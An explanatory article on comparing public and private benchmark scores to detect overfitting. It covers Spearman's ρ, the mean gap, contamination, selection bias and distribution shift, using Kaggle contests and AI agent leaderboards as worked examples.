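# Rank correlation between public and private benchmark scores as a test for overfitting

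## What are public and private scores, and how can a test set be overfitted?

In machine learning, a test set is a collection of questions with known answers that developers keep out of the training data and use to measure how well a system works. Many competitions and benchmarks divide the test set in two. Developers see a system's score on the first part, called the public score, while they are still working on the system. They see its score on the second part, called the private score, only at the end. Comparing the two scores is a check on overfitting, which occurs when a system learns chance features of one particular set of questions along with, or instead of, a skill that carries over to new ones.

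When checking for overfitting, a score counts as public if developers receive it while they are still working, even if the questions are secret and whatever the organisers call the test set. For example, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in which programs must infer the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples, kept 100 of their tasks hidden and called the set private. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on it, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and they acknowledged that overfitting was a risk.

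### The split on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website founded in 2010 that hosts machine learning competitions, made the two-part test set familiar. By July 2026 its archive held 18.7 million submissions to 11,930 competitions, according to *Stranded Credentials* (2026). *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, describes how these competitions usually work. Kaggle shuffles the public and private items together and releases the whole test set without its labels (the correct answers), so entrants should not be able to tell which items belong to which part. Entrants submit predictions for every item. Kaggle's server scores both parts but posts only the public score on the leaderboard. After the deadline it releases the private scores, which decide the winner.

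*Fake or Real* (2025) describes a European Space Agency competition with typical settings. Entrants received pairs of texts and had to pick the real one from each. The public score covered 45% of the test texts and the private score the other 55%. Each entrant could submit three times a day and had to nominate one or two solutions for the final ranking. The public score did not count toward that ranking, but it was one of the few things entrants could use to choose which solutions to nominate.

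Some competitions vary this design. In Kaggle's code competitions, entrants submit a program, which the platform has run at submission since May 2019, so even the test inputs can stay hidden. The split is usually random, as Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* notes, but forecasting contests tend to split by date. Organisers of biomedical challenges use much the same design, and Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, see Scale AI's private leaderboards for language models as an extension of it.

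### Adaptive overfitting

Roelofs and colleagues use the term adaptive overfitting for overfitting that comes from reusing a test set. Defining it exactly takes two quantities. A loss function puts a number on each error; the simplest one for a classifier gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is the error rate. Take a classifier f, a test sample S of n items (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the distribution D from which those items came. Then:

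- the test loss, L(f, S) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), is the average loss over the n items in the sample;
- the population loss, L(f, D) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], is the expected loss on a fresh item from the same distribution.

Anyone with the labels can compute the test loss, L(f, S), but people want to know the population loss, L(f, D), which they can only estimate. Roelofs and colleagues call the difference, L(f, D) − L(f, S), the adaptivity gap. When this gap is large and positive, the system makes more errors on new data than its test result suggested.

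The test loss is a good estimate of the population loss if developers choose their classifiers without any knowledge of the test set S. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard guarantee that, for k classifiers fixed in advance and n test items, the probability that any test loss differs from its population loss by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 4,000 test items and 1,000 classifiers, the chance of any difference larger than four percentage points is below 0.6%.

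The guarantee no longer holds once a developer looks at the scores before building the next system. The fiftieth submission then depends on the scores of the first 49, and through them on the particular labels in S. A developer acting in good faith can create this dependence just by raising a setting, seeing the score rise and keeping the change.

Roelofs and colleagues use private loss to estimate the population loss, so they approximate the adaptivity gap as private loss minus public loss. They assume that entrants may have fitted their systems to the public part of the test set but not to the private part, from which they had no feedback. When higher scores are better, the sign reverses, and overfitting makes the private score lower than the public one. The approximation depends on both parts coming from the same distribution, and it becomes less accurate as the parts get smaller.

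### Climbing a leaderboard by coin toss

Blum and Hardt show how far feedback alone can carry an entrant who has no skill and never reads a question. In their example the task has 12,000 items, each with a label of 0 or 1. The leaderboard uses 4,000 of the labels for the public score, and the entrant does not know which 4,000. The method has four steps:

1. Fill in every answer by coin toss and submit the result. Do this k times.
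2. Write down the public score of each submission.
3. Discard the submissions that scored below 50%.
4. For each item, take the majority vote of the submissions that remain, and submit those votes as the final entry.

A submission of coin-toss guesses gets about half of the public labels right, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points when there are 4,000 labels. The submissions that score above 50% average about 50.6%, or some 25 more right answers than the expected 2,000. They do so by luck, but because every submission is scored on the same labels, each of these submissions gives slight information about them. A majority vote among the submissions that scored above 50% combines this information. By simple probability, the vote would match about 53.6% of the public labels after 100 submissions and about 57% after 400.

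The private score, computed on the other 8,000 labels, stays near 50% however many submissions the entrant makes. The entrant kept or discarded each submission by its public score, which does not depend on the private labels. The kept submissions are therefore still random guesses on the private items, and so is their majority vote. Blum and Hardt's simulation showed the same pattern. As submissions accumulated, the reported public loss fell well below one half, while the loss on an independent test set stayed close to one half.

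The false advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public items. Rounding the scores does little to prevent this unless the rounding is coarse. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is much finer than the chance fluctuations the attack exploits. Those are of the order of 1/√n, or about 0.016 here.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, report that √(k/n) is the right order for the worst case in any two-class problem. They also prove that questions with many possible answers are harder to exploit. Their bound has two terms. The one that dominates when submissions are few is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of classes, and the other is k/n. The ARC Prize's hidden set has 100 reported scores for every task, so k/n is far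 above 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. This is a reason to be cautious about those scores, but it is hardly evidence that anyone overfitted.

A well-meaning analyst might easily overfit the public test set by choosing a model's inputs according to their leaderboard scores. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, using brain-scan measurements from an Alzheimer's disease study. They split 628 samples into training, public and final sets of roughly equal size, and shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement could truly predict them. They then fitted a separate regression to each of 300 measurements, submitted all 300 to the public leaderboard, and combined the best scorers in a single model. As that model grew from one measurement to 30, its error fell on the public set and rose on the final set. The final error rose,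 rather than staying flat like the coin-toss entrant's private score, because each useless measurement added noise to the predictions.

These demonstrations show that overfitting can happen, but Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting across 120 real Kaggle competitions. Blum and Hardt also proposed a remedy called the Ladder, which posts a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best.

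### Contamination and distribution shift

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it was supposed to work out. Unlike adaptive overfitting, which relies on feedback from test scores, contamination requires no leaderboard or second attempt.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four base models (language models that have had only their first, general round of training). Each model received a few solved examples followed by a test question, and was allowed to keep writing past its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote further questions from the same test set, in order and with their answers, although none of them had been in its input. One copied problem included a typing error from the original. The model reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval,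 a set of programming exercises, and 80% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The researchers then recomputed the scores with no credit for leaked items. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The lower figure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the leaked questions unaided. Still, a model like this could not rely on recall on a private set that had never leaked, so its private score would fall below its public one even if nobody had tuned it against a leaderboard. A private set is also hard to keep secret because, as Truong and colleagues point out, testing a commercial model means sending it every question in full, and the provider can log the questions.

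Distribution shift, a real difference in kind or difficulty between the public and private questions, can make the scores differ without any overfitting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's description of a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, describes a deliberate example. The 25 public games are meant to show people the format, and the designers made them easier for both humans and machines. The 110 private games are much harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. A system that had never seen any of the games would be expected to score lower on the private set. Partly for this reason, the foundation leaves public-set scores off its official leaderboard.

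In forecasting contests, the schedule can cause a milder shift between the public and private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the M5 competition on Walmart sales, where the public and private scores came from separate phases, and shoppers may behave differently from one month to the next.

The foundation had reason to want the shift. If the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, developers can generate many similar tasks, train on those, and do well on both sets. Public and private scores would then agree, so comparing them would not reveal the overfitting.

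Public and private scores can also differ by chance, even after a fair split. In a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 3,600 public and 8,400 private items, Blum and Hardt found that the top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, the reverse of what overfitting would produce. They split the private data at random 20 times to see how much scores varied by chance, and the original difference was within one standard deviation.

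### Order and level

A leaderboard shows how systems rank and how high they score, and one can carry over to another dataset when the other does not. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues that in image recognition, model rankings carried over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but accuracies did not, even between similar datasets. It makes this claim less confidently for language models, whose unequal exposure to test-like training data can also change the ranking.

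The ranking of submissions can also change considerably while their average score stays about the same. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) lists seven submissions to a Kaggle contest on reasoning puzzles, with an average public score of 83.4% and an average private score of 83.7%. The submission with the best public score, 85.6%, came second to last in private with 83.2%, and the one with the best private score, 86.0%, had been fourth in public.

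Patel attributes the first submission's drop to overfitting. Distribution shift cannot explain it, because the same generators produced both sets of puzzles, but noise could. The whole test had only about 500 puzzles, and on half that number, a system that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, nearly the size of the drop.

Any comparison of public and private scores therefore needs to check whether the systems keep the same order on the private set and whether their average score holds. The Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well the two orders agree, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The mean gap, written Δ, is the mean private score minus the mean public score, so it is negative when the public scores are higher on average.

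## How is the Spearman correlation calculated, and what do its values mean?

The Spearman rank correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. As de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, explain, the ordinary coefficient, Pearson's r, is high when pairs of numbers lie close to a straight line. To calculate ρ, rank the systems by public score, rank them again by private score, and put the two lists of ranks into Pearson's formula:

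ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here rᵢ is the public rank of system i, sᵢ is its private rank, and r̄ and s̄ are the average ranks. A system increases the numerator if its ranks are both above or both below average, and decreases it if one is above and the other below. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

If no two systems tie, each ranking is just the numbers from 1 to n in some order. Both sums of squares then equal n(n² − 1)/12, and the formula reduces to a shortcut that uses only the difference dᵢ = rᵢ − sᵢ between each system's two ranks:

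ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

### A worked example

Suppose six systems have the public scores below. In case one, every system scores 10 points lower on the private set. In case two, the private scores cover the same range as the public ones, but the systems rank in a different order.

| System | Public score | Public rank | Private score, case one | Private score, case two | Private rank, case two | d | d² |
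|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | 70 | 65 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 75 | 2 | 65 | 75 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 3 | 60 | 55 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| D | 65 | 4 | 55 | 80 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 60 | 5 | 50 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 55 | 6 | 45 | 70 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

In case one, the order stays the same, so every d is 0 and ρ = 1. The public mean is 67.5 and the private mean is 57.5, so the mean gap Δ is −10.

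In case two the squared differences add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 36)/(6 × 35) = 1 − 216/210 ≈ −0.03. This is as close to zero as ρ can get with six untied systems, because an exact zero would need Σd² = 35, and Σd² is always even when there are no ties. The private mean is 67.5, the same as the public mean, so Δ = 0.

### Tied scores

If system C had scored 75 on the public benchmark, level with B, the two would share second and third place and each would get the average rank of 2.5. The public ranks would then be 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4, 5, 6. With the private scores of case two, the numerator of the full formula would be −2.5 and the two sums of squares 17 and 17.5, so ρ = −2.5/√(17 × 17.5) ≈ −0.14. C's extra five points would also raise the public mean, making Δ about −0.8.

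The shortcut would give −0.13 here, which is slightly wrong because the public ranks are no longer the numbers 1 to 6. With more ties, the error can be large. If all six systems had the same public score, there would be no public order to compare, and the full formula would give 0/0, which is undefined, but the shortcut would give 0.5 whatever the private order. StatsRef's *Rank correlation* says that tied ranks require the full formula, and statistical software such as SAS averages the tied ranks and uses that formula (*The CORR Procedure*).

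On one real leaderboard with small groups of ties, the shortcut gives nearly the same ρ as the full formula. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems on which an AI agent must write a patch that passes a set of tests. They then used the stricter tests to re-mark the patches from the top 30 agents. ρ is calculated here as it would be for a public and private split, although the tasks and patches stayed the same. Four of the agents had tied at 71.2% on the original tests, and four tied at 61.2% on the stricter ones. The paper's leaderboard positions break these ties arbitrarily, and applying the shortcut to those positions gives ρ ≈ 0.83. Using average ranks and the full formula gives 0.82.

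Ties also limit how high ρ can go. If A, B and C tied in public, D, E and F also tied, and the private scores were all different, ρ could not exceed 0.88, even if every system in the first group beat every system in the second. Ties are common in contests with few questions. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for AI agents that handle industrial maintenance, where the 13 teams in one track had only five different public scores.

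### From ρ to places on the leaderboard

The shortcut also works backwards. Rearranging it gives the typical distance, in places, between a system's two ranks (strictly, the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large moves):

typical move = √[(1 − ρ)(n² − 1)/6]

For 30 systems, a ρ of 0.98 means a typical move of 1.7 places, 0.82 means about 5, and 0 means about 12.

Counting how many systems changed place can therefore mislead. Yu and colleagues compared their stricter tests with UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark. UTBoost changed the positions of 24 of the 30 agents, but ρ was still 0.98 because nearly all of the moves were tiny. The stricter tests changed all 30 positions and gave a ρ of 0.82. The formula for ρ squares the differences in rank, so a few large moves have a large effect on it. Under the stricter tests, one agent fell from 7th to 18th and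 another rose from 25th to 14th, which together account for about a third of Σd².

Researchers have not agreed on a cutoff between a high ρ and a low one. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) uses 0.85 as its threshold for a stable ranking. Yu and colleagues call 0.82 a sign of substantial instability, while Patel and colleagues describe 0.69 as a moderate signal. If agents typically move five places in a ranking of 30, that matters a lot to someone choosing the best agent, but much less to someone who only wants to avoid the worst ones.

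The value also depends on which systems are included. The 30 leading agents had original scores between 70.4% and 78.8%, so solving one more task, worth 0.2 points, could change an agent's rank. Yu and colleagues also rescored 29 agents that worked only through a command line, using the same stricter tests. These agents' original scores were much further apart, from 8.0% to 74.4%, and their published ranks give ρ ≈ 0.99.

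### Why ρ and Δ answer different questions

In case one, the private score was the public score minus 10. More generally, if every private score equals a + b × (public score), where a and b are the same for all systems and b is positive, the systems rank in the same order on both benchmarks and ρ = 1. The mean gap, Δ = a + (b − 1) × (mean public score), can still be any size.

Conversely, ρ can change while Δ stays the same. Reassigning the same private scores among the systems doesn't change the private mean, but it can move ρ anywhere between −1 and 1. In case two, for example, A and C each lost 15 points and D and F each gained 15, so the changes cancelled out in the mean.

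The best command-line agent's score fell from 74.4% to 58.0% and the weakest's from 8.0% to 5.6%, so each lost roughly a quarter of its score. The average fell by 12.8 points, but the agents' order barely changed.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found the same separation between ranking accuracy and score accuracy when he predicted agents' full benchmark results from a subset of the tasks. He measured the accuracy of the predicted scores by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. When he held out one agent at a time, the best selection methods averaged ρ = 0.95 and R² = 0.90 over eight benchmarks. When he held out every agent built on a particular scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, ρ fell only to 0.92 but R² fell to 0.65. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² fell below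 zero while ρ stayed above 0.90, so the predictions were usable for ranking the agents but not for estimating their scores.

### The four combinations

Since ρ and Δ can vary separately, there are four broad outcomes. The table gives an example of each and the interpretation that comes to mind first.

| ρ | Gap | Example | First reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | UTBoost's re-marking of 30 agents: ρ = 0.98, Δ = −0.7 | Public scores are a fair guide to both order and level. |
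| High | Large | Command-line agents in Yu and colleagues: ρ ≈ 0.99, Δ = −12.8 | Public scores run high, but they still pick out the better systems. |
| Low | Small | Execution track in Patel and colleagues: ρ = −0.13, Δ = −1.4 | The average holds, but a system's public place says little about its private place. |
| Low | Large | Case two with 10 points taken off every private score: ρ ≈ −0.03, Δ = −10 | Public scores run high, and by different amounts for different systems. |

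High ρ with a large gap is a familiar pattern in image recognition. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a test in which researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched the size of ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, but was otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Distribution shift alone can produce a large gap, so the gap by itself is weak evidence of overfitting.

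Patel and colleagues' planning track belongs in the same row, though less clearly. Its 20 teams scored 11.3 points lower on average on the private benchmark than on the public one, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was ρ = 0.69. The public scores would have given a developer some help in choosing between two teams, but would have overstated the teams' ability.

A low ρ with a small gap is easy to overinterpret. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance. But only 13 teams took part, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% confidence interval for ρ of roughly −0.64 to 0.45, so the results are also consistent with a moderate positive correlation.

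The last combination looks most like overfitting, because the systems fitted most closely to the public questions would fall furthest. Contamination can have the same effect. ERNIE, for example, fell from first place to last once leaked questions earned no credit. But models can also be unevenly prepared without any cheating or leaderboard tuning. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) speculates that some of the variation in models' results across benchmarks reflects how much each model trained on a given kind of task. If the private set contains a different mix of tasks, these training differences could change both the average score and the ranking.

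### Pearson's r and Kendall's τ

Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, so it reflects how far apart systems are. This helps when two systems differ by a tenth of a point and a third trails by 20, because ρ treats each of those differences as one place. De Winter and colleagues found that r also varies slightly less than ρ from sample to sample when the data are normally distributed, and they recommend it for data without extreme values. *Myths About Linear and Monotonic Associations* argues that the usual advice to avoid r whenever a relation is curved is too strict, and gives families of distributions where r remains a reasonable measure.

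One odd system can dominate Pearson's r. If a broken seventh system that scores 0 on both sets is added to case two, r jumps from −0.03 to 0.90, while ρ rises only to 0.36. The public scores are still as useless as before for telling the six working systems apart. In a larger simulation, *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* added an outlier to 100 pairs of unrelated numbers. Pearson's r grew as the outlier moved further away, while ρ did not change with the distance. Several outliers together inflated both coefficients, so a leaderboard with a handful of broken entries needs cleaning whichever one the analyst uses. De Winter and colleagues found that with heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are common, choosing ρ over r could cut the sampling variation by about 20%.

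Kendall's τ also compares rankings, but it does so one pair of systems at a time. A pair is concordant if the same system scores higher on both sets and discordant if the order reverses. Without ties, τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Case two has 7 concordant and 8 discordant pairs, so τ = (7 − 8)/15 ≈ −0.07. A version called τ_b adjusts the denominator for ties.

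For leaderboards, τ seems easier to interpret than ρ. As Ndzomga points out, (τ + 1)/2 is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of systems has the same order in both rankings, so a τ of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs do. (With ties this is only approximate.) ρ has no such simple interpretation, and its main advantage is that more published comparisons report it. R-universe's *Correlation Types* considers τ less direct to interpret, but prefers it to ρ for normally distributed data because it is more robust and more efficient. The two are not interchangeable, since τ is usually smaller than ρ for the same rankings. Ndzomga's results for unfamiliar scaffolds, for instance, had a ρ of 0.92 and a τ of 0.80.

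### What a correlation of zero leaves open

A ρ of 0 means that private ranks have no overall tendency to rise or fall as public ranks rise. The true ρ is 0 if public and private scores are unrelated, but it can also be 0 if they are related in a way that produces no such tendency.

ρ can be 0 even when the public score perfectly predicts the private score. For example, five systems might have public scores of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, and private scores of 70, 50, 30, 50 and 70. Their public ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their private ranks, with ties averaged, are 1.5, 3.5, 5, 3.5 and 1.5. The five products in the numerator of the formula are 3, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and −3, which add up to zero, so ρ = 0. r and τ are also 0. But a public score of 60 goes with a private score of 30, and the private score rises as the public score moves away from 60 in either direction.

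Something like this could happen if the leading entrants had strong systems, the middle ones had climbed by tuning to the public questions, and the lowest had sound systems that they never tuned. It is hard to say how often real leaderboards look like that, but similar curved relations occur in other data. Karch, Perez-Alonso and Bergsma (2024), in *Beyond Pearson's Correlation*, used data on 80 people aged 4 to 25 from a study of how well people tell their emotions apart. This ability declined from childhood to adolescence and then recovered. Tests based on r, ρ and τ did not detect a relation with age (p = 0.18 for ρ). A test based on distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are completely unrelated, did detect one (p = 0.04).

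## What does a lower private average show?

A negative mean gap (Δ) means that average scores are lower on the private questions than on the public ones. Developers may have tuned their systems to the public questions, but the gap can also come from reporting the luckiest of several attempts, harder private questions, or chance.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate these causes for a single system. Let P be its public score and Q its private score. Let A and B be the scores it would get on an unlimited supply of new questions of the public kind and the private kind. Then:

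Q − P = (A − P) + (B − A) + (Q − B)

- A − P is negative when the public score is higher than the system would get on new questions of the same kind. Tuning, selection and luck can all cause this.
- B − A is negative when the private kind of question is harder.
- Q − B is luck on the private questions, which averages out to zero.

An analyst knows only a system's public score, P, and its private score, Q. As Recht and colleagues point out, the analyst therefore cannot tell from one system's scores whether the private score is lower because of tuning or because the private questions are harder.

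### Selection bias in the best score

Suppose a developer makes k equally good attempts, scores them all on the public set and reports the highest score. Each score is the same true value plus noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score tends to be too high because it usually comes from a lucky attempt. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the highest score should exceed the true value by about 0.85σ for three attempts, 1.16σ for five and 1.54σ for ten. These figures follow from a table in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026). For other values of k, *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) uses Blom's approximation, σ·Φ⁻¹((k − 0.375)/(k + 0.25)), where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a standard normal score.

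On a test of n questions, the score of a system that gets a share p of them right has a standard deviation of σ = √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 questions, that is 5 points at 50% accuracy and 4 points at 80%. If a developer picks the highest public score from ten attempts that are all 50% accurate, that score will be 7.7 points too high on average. The developer did not use the private score to choose, so it has no such excess, and the expected fall is the full 7.7 points. Choosing the winner this way inflates its public score but does not make the system worse.

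Picking the best of several attempts inflates the score less when the attempts are similar. If two versions of a system get mostly the same questions right, an easy set of questions raises both scores together, so only the noise that differs between them can affect which one wins. If c is the correlation between any two attempts' right and wrong answers, the inflation is √(1 − c) times what it would be for uncorrelated attempts.

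*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives an idea of how large c can be. It compared 66 image classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, both were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. These figures give a c of roughly 0.6, which would cut the excess by more than a third. The next table applies this value of c to a 100-question test at 50% accuracy.

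| Attempts, k | Expected excess of the best score | Independent noise, points | Similar attempts (c = 0.6), points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 12.5 | 7.9 |

Attempts also differ in quality, which reduces the bias further because a good attempt can win without much luck. Viakhirev and colleagues measured this with eight configurations of one small language model, which differed in their prompts and in how randomly the model chose its words. They repeatedly drew 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and picked the configuration with the highest score. Each score had noise of about 6 points, so if the configurations had been equally accurate and independent, the winning score would have exceeded their true accuracy by about 8.5 points. Instead, it exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy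 by 3.09 points on average. The winner was not always the best configuration, so its true accuracy averaged 0.44 points below the best one's. Its score would therefore have fallen by about 3.5 points on a private set.

The same bias affects a leaderboard of unrelated systems. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked the models on 14 benchmarks using a random half of the questions, then rescored them on the other half. Nobody could have tuned a model to one random half more than the other, but the top model's two scores still differed by 2.38 points on average, and the fifth model's by 1.23. They also estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% on the full SWE-bench Verified, which has 173 entries, is 0.9 points too high. Keeping questions private doesn't prevent this bias if people use the private scores to pick the winner.

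The effect on Δ depends on which scores go into the average. If each entrant's public score is the best of its own attempts, all the public scores are inflated, and Δ falls by the average inflation. If the analyst averages every submission, lucky and unlucky scores cancel out. An average over only the leaders of the public leaderboard is also biased, even if each entrant made a single attempt.

Developers don't always disclose how many attempts they made. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and independent, the best would score, on average, about 2σ too high. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's advantage would have been genuine.

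### Tuning to the public questions

Tuning uses the scores to build the next attempt, and it can inflate the public score much more than selection, which only keeps one of a set of finished attempts. For the coin-toss entrant described earlier, reporting the best of 400 submissions would give about 52.3%, but the majority vote reaches about 57%. With k attempts, the inflation from picking the best score grows roughly as √(log k), whereas the inflation from combining information from all of them can grow as √k.

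If entrants are mostly tuning to the public questions, their public scores should keep rising over time while their private scores level off. Roelofs and colleagues examined the four Kaggle competitions scored on accuracy that had the most submissions, and found that private scores rose along with public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* reports that private scores improved only very gradually in the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores. That is consistent with tuning, but private scores could also improve slowly because the private set differs in kind from the public one.

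### Harder private questions

Even two parts of the same benchmark can differ in difficulty, style or construction. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a benchmark. It used a model known to have been trained on one part of GSM8K but not the other. None of the methods could reliably tell the two parts apart, and with one method, other differences between the parts could produce a false sign of training.

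*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models use real software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models scored lower on the private tasks, and the changes ranged from +0.8 to −9.6 points. The average change was −8.4 for OpenAI's models, −5.2 for Google's, −4.8 for Anthropic's and −3.8 for open-source models. Because nearly all the models fell, harder private tasks are a plausible explanation for part of the gap, but they less easily explain why OpenAI's models fell more than twice as far as the open-source ones. The public tasks had been released with their reference solutions, so exposure to them might be a factor, but models from one company may also share strengths that suit the public tasks. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of memorisation.

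### Subtracting the fall of an untuned system

The most direct way to measure the difference in difficulty is to take a system that nobody tuned on the public set, run it on both sets, and subtract its change from the entrants' change:

corrected gap = Δ(entrants) − Δ(untuned reference)

Suppose the entrants average 70% on the public set and 60% on the private set, so that Δ = −10 points. An untuned reference scores 65% and 58%, a change of −7 points. Subtracting this change leaves a corrected gap of −3 points, which can be attributed to tuning and selection. If the analyst chose the reference from several candidates because it scored well on the public set, its drop will be too large and the correction will hide some of the effect of tuning.

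The calculation assumes that harder questions would lower the entrants' scores and the reference's score by the same number of points. This is often false if they differ much in ability. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, the best classifier lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5. Using a weak classifier as the reference would have greatly overstated the drop to expect from a strong entrant. It is safer to run several untuned systems of different abilities, fit a line that predicts private score from public score, and measure how far the entrants fall below it.

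*CleanScore* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to look for exposure to test questions. In one experiment, fine-tuning (further training) lowered a model's accuracy by nine points overall. Where there had been no leak, the difference between its scores on public questions and on fresh versions of them did not detectably change. The drop affected both scores, so the subtraction removed it.

Another experiment showed that subtracting the private score from the public score can miss part of the effect of training on public problems. Researchers trained a model on the public wording of 100 GSM8K problems. Its accuracy rose by 15 points on that wording and by 8.5 points on versions it had never seen, so the gap widened by only 6.5 points.

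If no untuned system is available, each entrant's first submission is a reasonable substitute, because the entrant had no feedback yet. An analyst can compare how its score changes from public to private with the change for the entrant's best public submission. Harder private questions should lower both scores, while tuning should mainly lower the best submission's. Roelofs and colleagues made a similar comparison in the four popular competitions. For each submission, they calculated the probability that a random split would produce a public-private difference at least as large as the one observed. The top 10% of submissions had the least likely differences, and first submissions had the most likely. The differences were still small. The top public scores were clearly too high in only one competition, by about one point.

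The score of an entrant's best submission still reflects both tuning and selection, because the entrant picked it for its high public score. With results for each question, an analyst can separate the two by applying Xu and colleagues' method to the public set alone. The analyst picks each entrant's best attempt on a random half of the public questions and rescores it on the other half. The drop between the halves comes from selection, since any tuning affected both. This drop will be about 1.4 times as large as it would be on the full public set, because each half has fewer questions. Any further drop from the second half to the private set is evidence of tuning if it exceeds the reference's drop.

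An analyst who suspects only one entrant can use the others as a rough reference. *GIM* (2026) estimated the abilities of 47 model configurations separately from public and private questions. The two sets of estimates had a Pearson correlation of about 0.97, and no configuration stood out as much better on the public questions. This is good evidence against tuning or contamination in a few models, but weaker evidence against a small effect common to all of them.

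### Why adding systems does not make the gap certain

Analysts often estimate the uncertainty of a mean by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of systems. This can greatly underestimate the uncertainty of Δ, because all the systems answer the same questions. If the private set happens to contain several unusually hard questions, nearly every system's score falls.

Suppose J systems of similar ability each get a share p of the questions right, and c is again the correlation between two systems' results. Under a random split, the standard error of Δ is approximately:

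√{ p(1 − p) × [c + (1 − c)/J] × (1/n_public + 1/n_private) }

With 100 questions in each set, p = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the standard error is 7.1 points for one system, 5.7 for ten and 5.5 for a thousand. Adding systems reduces only the (1 − c)/J term. Using 400 questions in each set would halve the standard error for any number of systems.

Blum and Hardt saw this shared movement when they randomly split the photo-quality data. In each split, most of the top 50 submissions did better on the same half. Blum and Hardt attribute the original public-private difference to a chance imbalance in the number of hard photos. Similarly, the planning-track gap of −11.30 points in the contest for industrial maintenance agents is an average over 20 teams, but it could be much less certain than an average of 20 independent measurements.

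A test can contain less independent data than its number of questions suggests. Among the 34 Kaggle accuracy competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied, most had mean gaps within two points of zero, with about as many above zero as below. Five had larger gaps. One of these had a split that was not random, and three had a public or private set of only 90 to 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but they were all brain recordings from seven people, so for some purposes it was more like a test with seven questions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

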